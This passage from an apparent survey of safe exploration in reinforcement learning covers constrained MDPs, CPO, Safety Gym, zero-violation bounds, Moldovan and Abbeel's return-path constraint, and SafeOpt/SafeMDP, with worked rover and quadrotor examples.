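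The strictest version requires g(s) ≥ h in every state the agent visits, with high probability over the whole run. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) adopt it in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* because most guarantees for CMDPs hold only after the policy has converged or only in expectation, and they consider neither sufficient when a single violation can cause damage. They are right about irreplaceable machines, but when harm accumulates gradually, as with wear, energy use or discomfort, it is more natural to limit the average, and a constraint on every step would be needlessly strict.

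### Constrained Policy Optimization

A walking robot with a neural network policy has far too many states for a linear program. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed CPO, an algorithm that aims to keep such a policy close to its budget at every update, not just at the end of training.

CPO first runs the current policy πₖ and collects trajectories. From these it estimates two "advantages" for each action: A(s, a) is the extra return from taking a once in state s and then following πₖ again, and A_C(s, a) is the extra cost. It then looks for the new policy π that solves

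maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The states in these expectations come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action distributions differ. The policies within distance δ of the old one form the trust region.

The trust region is necessary because the predicted cost is based on the states that the old policy visits. A robot that learns to lean further into a turn will reach places where the old data say little about the cost. If the new policy stays close to the old one, it visits similar states, and the prediction cannot be far wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that

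J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state.

The bound is loose when γ is near 1. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the new policy to exceed the budget by 140. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Limiting the overshoot to 1 with the same γ and ε_C would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical, so CPO uses the trust region instead. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to satisfy constraints at every step with high probability, makes the same substitution for the same reason.

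Even the loose bound assumes that the agent solves the update exactly, and CPO only approximates it. CPO treats the return and the cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, and it estimates all three from samples. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold, but a small batch may miss a rare disaster, as in CVaR training. If a bad step puts the policy so far over budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. In theory, no such step is needed if the first policy is within budget.

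In tests on simulated robots, the agent had to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. A primal-dual baseline usually met the cost limit by the end of training but went over or under it along the way. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but substantially reduced its reward. Results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the four-legged robot incurred massive costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO held the average cost close to the limit throughout training. In most tasks, however, that cost included an extra term, a learned estimate of the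 chance of entering an unsafe state soon, similar to the safety critics in later work. This safety margin offset nearly all of CPO's approximation error.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. A point robot, a small car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1, and the tests set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Ray et al. recorded the cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the final policy.

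The comparison reversed the 2017 result. Methods with a learned multiplier stayed close to the budget, while CPO often exceeded it. This fits the weakness described above. CPO relies on each approximate step being right, whereas a multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 a group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium, which carries the tasks over to newer software and adds others, though the original suite is also still in use. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) report that SOOPER clearly beat other recent methods on these tasks in both safety and reward. SOOPER falls back on a conservative policy when its predicted cost gets too high. An agent can score well on such a benchmark and still do a great deal of harm. If it trains for 10 million steps and stays within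 a cost budget of 25 in every episode, it may spend 250,000 of those steps in unsafe contact.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

For problems small enough to tabulate, some algorithms keep every policy within budget from the first episode, with high probability. In the vehicle example, the designers know that the road is free of wrecks and the short cut has a wreck rate of at most 0.2. If the agent takes the short cut on a random 5% of trips, its expected cost is at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is within budget whatever the true rate is. After 4,000 trips, it has tried the short cut about 200 times. If the true rate is 3%, it has had about six wrecks, and the 95% upper limit on the rate has dropped to roughly 6%. The agent can then take the short cut on one trip in six, and this share approaches a third as it gathers more data.

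The robust agent in the previous section had the same information and never left the road. The constrained agent can explore because its budget, d, permits a small number of wrecks. With d = 0, it would never be allowed to leave the road.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm, OptPess-LP. For each state and action, the agent computes an uncertainty β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of visits and Z is a logarithmic term. It adds a multiple of β to the estimated reward, which makes unfamiliar actions more attractive, and (1 + HS)β to the estimated cost, which makes them look more dangerous, where H is the number of steps per episode and S is the number of states. The agent runs a policy known to be strictly safe, with expected cost d₀ < d, until that policy's pessimistic cost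 falls below (d + d₀)/2. After that, it solves a linear program before each episode to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d, and runs that policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, no policy the agent runs has an expected cost above d. Its regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy, grows at most in proportion to

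H³ √(S³AK) / (d − d₀)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on K. A is the number of actions. Regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP is so pessimistic in practice that it hardly explores. Their algorithm, also called DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that the penalty on cost is always at least as large as the error from choosing the wrong model, so the true cost stays within d even if the favourable model underestimates it. DOPE's regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √S.

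One of their tests concerns a wireless station that streams media to a device with a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each of an episode's ten steps, the station chooses a slow service or a fast one that costs 1. It tries to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. Both algorithms began with a policy designed for a budget of 1. Over 20 runs, neither exceeded the budget of 5, while an algorithm with optimism alone exceeded it by a wide margin. DOPE's regret began to level off, but OptPess-LP was still mostly running its initial policy. This is because OptPess-LP's formulas, at 95% confidence, keep the agent on that policy for at least 37 million episodes in a run of 100 million on this problem, which has 21 states and two actions.

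"Zero violation" in these theorems refers to expected cost. The station can use the fast service ten times in one episode without contradicting the theorems. A policy that destroys a machine once in 100 episodes also counts as safe if its expected cost is within the budget.

### Bounds without a known safe policy

If the agent knows that a policy with expected cost d₀ exists but not which policy it is, it cannot be sure of staying within budget in the first episode. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, allows some excess but keeps the weak total, in which later savings offset early excess, below a constant. It uses a multiplier and a tighter budget, d − εₖ, where the margin εₖ shrinks over time.

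Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, combine the same shrinking margin with Bayesian learning. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible dynamics and updates it after every step. Before each episode, it samples one model from this distribution, finds the best policy for that model under the current penalty on cost, and then adjusts the penalty. The final version, *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (AISTATS 2025), gives a regret bound proportional to H^2.5 S√(AK) and a bound on total excess cost that does not grow with K.

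A bound that does not grow can still be very large. If we set d₀ = 1 and ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for the streaming problem allow OptPess-PrimalDual about 160 million units of excess cost and the Bayesian algorithm about 500,000. An episode can exceed the budget by at most 5, so even the smaller bound allows 100,000 episodes of the worst possible behaviour. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual excess may be far lower, but a designer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on that.

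The Bayesian algorithm is described as not needing a known safe policy, but it still assumes that every model the initial distribution allows has some policy with a cost of at most d₀, and that the agent knows d₀. Its bounds are averages over that distribution, so they guarantee nothing if the distribution excludes the true dynamics.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy. If the policy may exceed the budget by a small amount ε and fall short of the best reward by ε, the agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without any constraint. If the policy must not exceed the budget at all, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the gap between d and the lowest achievable cost. In the streaming problem the station can avoid the fast service altogether, so ζ =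 5 and the stricter requirement takes four times as many episodes. With ζ = 0.1 it would take 10,000 times as many. The guarantee of staying within the budget covers only the policy that the agent returns at the end. During learning, the agent deliberately underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, which encourages it to try them.

*A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that keeps the policy within its expected-cost budget during learning, without a model of the dynamics. The method adds a logarithmic barrier term, such as b·log(d − J_C(π)), to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the budget, which steers the policy away before it reaches the limit. With b = 1, the vehicle's best policy takes the short cut on about 12% of trips, and with b = 0.1 on about 31%, close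 to the true optimum of a third. The method needs additional samples, of order 1/ε², compared with a leading method that allows violations during learning. It also has to start with a policy inside the budget, since the logarithm is undefined outside it.

### The price of the guarantees

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the zero-violation results assume the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes the safety costs, and is periodically reset.

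Bura and colleagues regard the safe policy as unavoidable. The constraint applies from the first episode, when the agent has no data, so the agent needs at least one policy that someone else has checked. That policy need not be good, and in their tests a less cautious one reduced regret only a little. The gap between its expected cost, d₀, and the budget, d, matters more. DOPE runs only the known policy for a number of episodes that grows as 1/(d − d₀)², so cutting the gap from 4 to 0.04 makes this wait 10,000 times longer. A designer who wants almost no failures sets d close to zero, which also makes the gap small, because it cannot exceed d. The wait is therefore longest where safety matters most. At d = 0 the guarantees do not apply, because they require d₀ to be below d and no policy can have a negative cost.

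When costs are observed, the agent receives a number at each step for the harm done. This is realistic when the cost is energy use or is based on a sensor's measurement of the distance to an obstacle. If the only cost is 1 for a wreck, the agent learns how dangerous the short cut is by having wrecks, as in the example above.

The assumption of resets matters most for the rover, which gets none. The vehicle's budget of 0.01 allows an average of one wreck per 100 trips, which a company with a large fleet might accept. An agent that has only one vehicle and uses the full budget will lose it after 100 trips on average. The agent can satisfy the constraint on every trip and still end up at the foot of the ledge, whereas the theorem assumes that the next episode starts back at the top.

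## Exploring only where a return path exists

A rover that nobody will reset can avoid most permanent losses by going only to places it can come back from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this rule into a constraint on exploration. People follow the rule without being told. A novice learning to fly a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off, and a skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley without a lift.

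### The recall test

The agent starts in a home state s₀ and holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. It follows an outbound policy π_o until a recall arrives at some time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

there is a π_r such that E[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from s_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

where s_T is the state in which the recall finds the agent. The average runs over the dynamics that the agent considers possible, the random events on the way out and the recall time. Many papers use δ for the probability of failure, but here a higher δ means more safety. At δ = 1 the agent must be certain of getting home, and at δ = 0 there is no constraint. A level slightly below 1 is usually necessary, because almost any physical system has a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks it. If the agent is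 sure that its environment is ergodic, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, so the constraint costs nothing where there are no traps.

Moldovan and Abbeel assume that a recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 the agent has about 100 steps on average. They informally describe the condition as being able to return whenever the experiment stops, but the formula requires this only on average over recall times. With the same γ, a plan that is harmless for 160 steps and then drives into a crater for certain still counts as 0.8-safe, because the recall has a just over 80% chance of coming first. The definition also allows a fixed recall time.

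### Three simpler definitions that fail

Labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones does not always work, because safety can depend on the rest of the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small MDP in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One continues with harmless actions and is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action until it ends in a trap with certainty. Similarly, if a patch of crusted sand holds on 99% of the rover's crossings, whether a plan is safe depends on how often it crosses the patch. One round trip succeeds with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, which is acceptable at δ = 0.98, but the probability that all fifty of fifty round trips succeed is only 37%.

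This objection does not hold if moves have fixed outcomes, because a move that works once then works every time. Later methods that do certify sets of states, such as the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), assume deterministic dynamics. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) tries to relax this assumption by describing sets of states from which a planned return path can withstand one random deviation.

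The definition requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible. Requiring only that a return path exist in each world would be too weak. Suppose the rover can slide down into a basin with two gullies, one that leads back up and one that is a trap, and it gives each gully a probability of one half of being the way out. A return path exists in both possible worlds, so the weaker requirement is met even at δ = 1, but any route the rover commits to gets it home with a probability of only one half. Requiring a single policy is somewhat too strict for a rover that could see from the basin floor which gully is open, because a return policy that depends only on the current state cannot use new observations. The rover can benefit from them only if it makes them from a place it can leave and then plans again.

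The third shortcut is to average the possible dynamics into one model and plan with that. Suppose the rover must climb a rock step to get home, and its wheels either can climb it or cannot, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt independently succeeds half the time, so the rover has a 99.9% chance of getting home within ten attempts. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will all the others, and the true probability is 50%. Averaging treats epistemic uncertainty about the step as randomness in each attempt, so it overestimates how much retrying helps. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise two earlier methods, by Hans and colleagues and by Geramifard and colleagues, for judging safety from a best estimate of the dynamics without accounting for its uncertainty.

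### Why the exact constraint is intractable

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding the δ-safety condition is NP-hard. An algorithm that decided it quickly in every case could also quickly solve a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which starts with a list of clauses such as (x or y or not z), each with three terms. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

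The proof encodes the formula in the agent's route home. Between a distant state S and the home state D, each clause has a row of three states, one for each of its terms. The agent can leave a state only if that state's term is true, and it believes that all 2ᵏ assignments of the k variables are equally likely. The outbound policy is to go from D to S and wait there. To get back, the agent has to pass through one state in every row, so a return path exists exactly when every clause contains a true term. If the formula can be satisfied, some return policy therefore succeeds from S with probability at least 1/2ᵏ. Otherwise, every return policy has a success probability of zero.

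Correlation between states makes this construction hard. If a state in the first row is open only when x is true and one in the seventh is open only when x is false, a route through both is always blocked, so the planner has to find a route without such conflicts. If each state opened independently, any route would have some chance of success.

The theorem as stated concerns whether any δ-safe policy exists, but the proof shows only that it is hard to check whether a given outbound policy is δ-safe. In the proof's construction, the agent could always be safe by staying at home. This gap matters little in practice, because a planner has to check the policies it considers. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel also report NP-hardness for a broader class of problems, by a reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem, the problem of deciding whether a route can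 visit every point of a network exactly once.

Researchers in formal verification have studied a problem closely related to the two-gully problem. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) examines whether one policy can reach its target with probability 1 in every world on a finite list of candidates. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) shows that this question is PSPACE-complete for a more general class of goals, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

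### A penalty for uncertain transitions

Since a planner cannot check the exact constraint efficiently, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one. They return to the averaged model, but add a penalty to every transition whose probability is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the unknown transition probability, P̄ is its average under the belief, and the expectation is over the belief. The penalty is never positive. It is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities, even when the outcome is random, so it applies only to epistemic uncertainty.

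The probability of getting home, computed in the averaged model with this penalty added, provably never exceeds the true probability under the belief. The averaged model's error depends on the difference between P and P̄ for each next state, multiplied by the agent's chance of getting home from that state. That chance is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty assumes the worst case, in which next states that are less likely under P than under P̄ lead home for certain and those that are more likely never do.

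One of the paper's grid worlds shows how the method can underestimate the probability of getting home. The agent assigns probability 0.2 to an unseen square being too high to climb, in which case moving east is irreversible. The penalty for each attempt to climb it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the averaged model each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average and the expected total penalty is 0.4. Its score for getting home is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, although the true probability is 0.8. The agent did not move east when the required probability of return, δ, was 1, but it did when δ was 0.6 or less. At δ = 0.7 it would refuse the move even though the move satisfies the constraint.

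Moldovan and Abbeel note that the penalty is twice as large as it needs to be in this setting. The sum includes two shortfalls, one for climbing the square and one for staying put, but only the first harms the agent. A penalty of 0.16 would give a score of exactly 0.8. Because of the doubling, the method gives a return probability of zero for the rock step that the rover can climb with probability 0.5.

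The penalty also makes it possible to plan in two stages. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP for the best return policy, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalties along the way. This gives each state s a score v(s), which is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there. The agent then solves a CMDP, using the linear program over visit frequencies, to maximise an exploration bonus subject to

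E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes at step t. The second term penalises uncertainty on the way out. The bonus can come from almost any existing exploration method, including R-max.

The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes and plans again from its new position. The solution to a CMDP is often a randomized policy, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in the experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore made the agent choose the action with the best safety score among those the plan gave a positive probability.

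### Grid worlds and a stretch of Mars

In the grid worlds, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent initially treats all heights as equally likely. It can descend any number of levels in one move but climb only one, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. The comparison agent uses a version of R-max whose bonus grows with the number of unseen squares a move would reveal.

In one of these worlds, the safe explorer uncovered the whole map, while R-max got stuck before seeing all of it. In another, the safe explorer at first did not move south-east because it had not found a way back. After seeing more of the map from other squares, it found a return path and made the move. R-max did not check for a return path before moving, and its third move was irreversible.

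Moldovan and Abbeel also ran the explorers on random grids with some squares blocked by walls. They did 1,000 runs on 10-by-10 grids, 500 on 20-by-20, 100 on 30-by-30 and 20 on 40-by-40. The agent explored a larger share of the grid with the safety constraint than without it.

The larger experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 cells of 20 by 20 metres. The prior belief about heights came from orbital measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and the simulated rover refined it with measurements that were more precise at close range. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5. Between neighbouring cells, it could therefore go down by 20 metres but up by only 1.75, which meant it could not directly reverse many downhill moves.

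Each explorer had 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it learned by the reduction in entropy, or remaining uncertainty about the heights.

| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Unconstrained | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

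The strictest of these explorers learned 2.4 times as much as the unconstrained one, and the most lenient 11 times as much. A level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. An explorer that applied a level of 0.98 to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the third counterexample also matters in practice. It planned faster, at 2.55 seconds per step, but the extra seconds the others needed would hardly delay a real rover. The experiment's rover was modelled on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which could cover only about 20 metres in the 16.6 minutes it takes to receive new instructions from Earth.

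The constrained rovers covered more ground than the unconstrained one, even though they had fewer permitted moves. Exploration bonuses assume an ergodic environment, and this terrain was not ergodic. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could learn little more in its remaining steps, while the constrained rovers skipped some promising moves and could continue exploring. Their advantage comes from the traps, and would disappear on terrain that the agent knew to be free of them.

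The rover learned almost five times as much when δ was relaxed from 0.98 to 0.70, but with no constraint it learned less than any of the constrained rovers. The best level for coverage must lie below 0.90, but Moldovan and Abbeel give no results between 0.70 and no constraint. They also do not report any variation between runs on the Martian terrain. An operator with a single rover would probably not choose 0.70 even if it were best for coverage, because it allows up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot return. The doubled penalty would reduce this to about 15% in simple cases like the one above.

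Newer experiments confirm that traps can stop learning. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks with an adjustable degree of irreversibility. In one task, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and higher settings place the goals closer to the edge. As the setting rose, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach increased from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with them. In a navigation task, agents that learned a return policy alongside the main task were also trapped in nearly every run at the highest setting. Shaik and Venkataraman attribute this to irreversibility because no agent was trapped in matching tasks where escape was possible. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since an agent can hardly be permanently trapped where nothing is irreversible. The failure of the learned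 return policies is more informative, because these agents practised returning but did not establish before each move that they could.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility from the agent's own experience. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the same state within K steps, and updates a running average for that state and action. It can therefore learn that a ledge is irreversible only by going over it. Shaik and Venkataraman tested this method in their comparison, and its agent got trapped like the others.

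### What the agent must know beforehand

The Martian rover could assess a slope before driving down it because the rule connecting slopes to movement was given and only the heights were unknown. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) that the method assumes a known function from a state's observable features to its dynamics. If wheel slip were also unknown, the method would need a prior over it, and the constraint would protect the rover only as far as the prior was right. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues also treat a state as safe if the agent can recover from it, but they replace the prior with a Lipschitz bound on unknown deterministic dynamics.

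The agent's beliefs about different places must also be correlated. These correlations make the exact problem hard, but the agent needs them to explore safely. In the grid world, the height of one square determines whether the agent can enter it from any of its neighbours, so observing that height once tells the agent about several moves. If the agent treated every transition as a separate unknown, it could learn about a move only by making it, and would have no safe way to extend its range.

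The number of cells also limits the method, because the planner has to solve two optimisation problems over all of them at every step. The largest test had 5,000 cells.

The return constraint also permits some harm. A rover could crush a scientific instrument and still drive home. At the same time, the constraint excludes what Roderick and colleagues call "safe islands", regions where the agent could operate safely but from which it could not return. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework also allows other constraints, alone or in combination, including a time limit on the return, a maximum probability of leaving a predefined safe set and a minimum expected reward.

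For long missions, the most serious weakness is that the algorithm redefines home at every step as the agent's current position. This is harmless when δ = 1, because an agent that can always return to its previous position can retrace its way to the start. But when δ = 0.98, the risk accumulates. If each of 100 moves had an independent 2% chance of being irreversible, the agent would have only a 13% chance of being able to return to its starting point. Roderick and colleagues therefore require safety over the whole run, not just at each step. The rule also doesn't account for earlier losses. If a rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its new home, and driving around on it counts as safe.

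## Growing a safe set from a known starting region

An agent that knows the dynamics but not the safety function g can start from a safe seed, a few states that someone has already checked, and expand it by measuring g. It uses each measurement to certify nearby states as safe before entering them, then measures g there and repeats.

### SafeOpt and Gaussian processes

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this idea with an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses among settings, such as the electrode configurations of a spinal stimulator, and can switch from any setting to any other. Each trial of a setting x gives a noisy reading of its performance, g(x). SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest g and must never try one where g is below the threshold h, so g measures both success and safety.

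To judge settings it has not tried, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The designer supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two points. The covariance usually falls with distance, at a rate set by a length-scale. After some readings y, the prediction at x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

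μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the points already measured, K is the matrix of covariances among those points, I is the identity matrix, and ν² is the noise variance.

With one noise-free reading y, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the formulas reduce to a mean of ρy and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two points. Suppose the reading is 1.0 and h = 0. At a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the mean minus two standard deviations is 0.03, just above the threshold. At a distant point with ρ = 0.5, the same calculation gives −1.23. The agent can regard the neighbour as safe, but it has to get closer to the distant point before it can tell whether that point is safe.

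SafeOpt uses the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets how cautious it is. It intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so the lower end l(x) never falls and the upper end u(x) never rises. A setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already in the safe set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two settings.

SafeOpt considers two kinds of safe setting. A potential maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound, so it may be the best setting. An expander is a setting where a sufficiently good reading would make a new setting count as safe. SafeOpt tries whichever potential maximiser or expander has the widest interval.

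SafeOpt tests expanders because it may have to go through mediocre settings to reach the best one. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not test settings barely above the threshold, and SafeOpt did better on average. An algorithm without any safety rule found higher values than both but tried unsafe settings.

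The other two tests used recorded data. In the first, the algorithms recommended films to a user and had to avoid any that the user had rated below a threshold, the average of all ratings. Starting from "Return of the Jedi", the unrestricted algorithm first recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth try, with "So I Married an Axe Murderer". SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, though across all users it very occasionally suggested a film below it. The second test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable configurations, while the unrestricted algorithm soon chose one that fell below the threshold.

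### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied SafeOpt to a real robot for the first time. A small commercial quadrotor had to move one metre sideways and settle there, and the algorithm tuned two numbers, called gains, in the quadrotor's position controller. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The initial gains were safe but performed poorly. Each trial lasted five seconds, and g was a score for how closely and smoothly the quadrotor reached its target.

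After 30 trials, the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, without ever trying a combination that performed below the threshold. Its first three trials were close together, near the initial gains, and later ones were farther apart. An ordinary optimiser would have started where its uncertainty was greatest, at gains that make the quadrotor unstable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L from this version of SafeOpt because it is one more number to tune in practice. This version treats a setting as safe if the lower end of the Gaussian process's interval there is at least h. The designer still has to specify how quickly g can change, but does so through the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length-scale of 0.05 for both gains because they thought a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to performance. A shorter length-scale is more cautious and requires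 more trials.

The clean record is weaker evidence of a low accident probability than it seems. The interval extended two standard deviations either way, and a normally distributed value falls below such an interval 2.3% of the time. If all 30 trials had been right at the limit of what the rule allows, with independent errors, the chance of no violation would have been about 50%. Most trials were probably well inside the limit, but the rule does not require this. The threshold is also an indirect measure of stability. An unstable quadrotor usually scores badly over a long enough trial, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say only that gains above the threshold are likely to be stable.

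### SafeMDP adds movement

The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists eight of the many algorithms derived from SafeOpt, including SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016). A quadrotor can switch from one pair of gains to any other between flights, but a rover cannot jump from one patch of safe ground to the next. It needs a safe path to each new state and a safe path back so that it doesn't get trapped.

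SafeMDP works with a finite set of states and known, deterministic dynamics. The agent starts in the safe seed and keeps a certified safe set, which it updates in each iteration as follows:

1. From all the readings so far, the agent computes a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on g for every state s.
2. It finds every state s that passes the safety test, which means that some state s′ in the current certified set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
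3. Of these states, it keeps those that it can enter in one step from the current set and from which it can get back to that set, in any number of steps, through states that pass the safety test. They form the new certified set.
4. It looks for expanders, the states s in the new set for which u(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one state s′ that has not yet passed the safety test.
5. It drives to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest safe path, and measures g there.

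The agent stops when there are no expanders left or when the widest interval among them is no more than a chosen accuracy ε.

SafeMDP needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's planner because it checks whether a state is safe separately from whether the agent can return from it. It uses a Gaussian process only to estimate the safety function g, then searches a known map for a path back.

### A strip of seven cells

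Suppose a rover is on a strip of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and can move one cell left or right. The true values of g are

1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.7

with h = 0, so only cell 4 is unsafe. The rover knows that g changes by at most L = 0.4 per cell, and its readings are accurate to 0.1. It starts at cell 0, the safe seed. For simplicity, suppose each reading happens to equal the true value, so that l is 0.1 below it and u is 0.1 above. The safety test then gives the following results.

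| Cell measured | Lower bound l | Lower bound one cell on (l − 0.4) | Lower bound two cells on (l − 0.8) | Cells ahead that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | none |

The reading at cell 0 is enough for cells 1 and 2 to pass, but the rover can enter only cell 1 in one step, so cell 2 has to wait for the next iteration. The reading at cell 2 lets the rover enter cell 3. After the rover measures cell 3, the upper bound there is 0.3. Since 0.3 − 0.4 is negative, even the most favourable value consistent with the reading would not make cell 4 pass. Cell 3 is therefore not an expander, and neither is any other cell, so the rover stops with a certified set of cells 0 to 3.

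Cells 5 and 6 are safe, and cell 6 is safer than cell 2, but the rover never reaches them because every path leads through cell 4, which is unsafe. Better instruments would not change this. SafeOpt could move straight to cell 5 if it had evidence that the cell was safe, but from cell 3 the safety test gives at most 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for cell 5, even with a perfect reading. With a second seed at cell 6, the rover could explore that side if someone placed it there.

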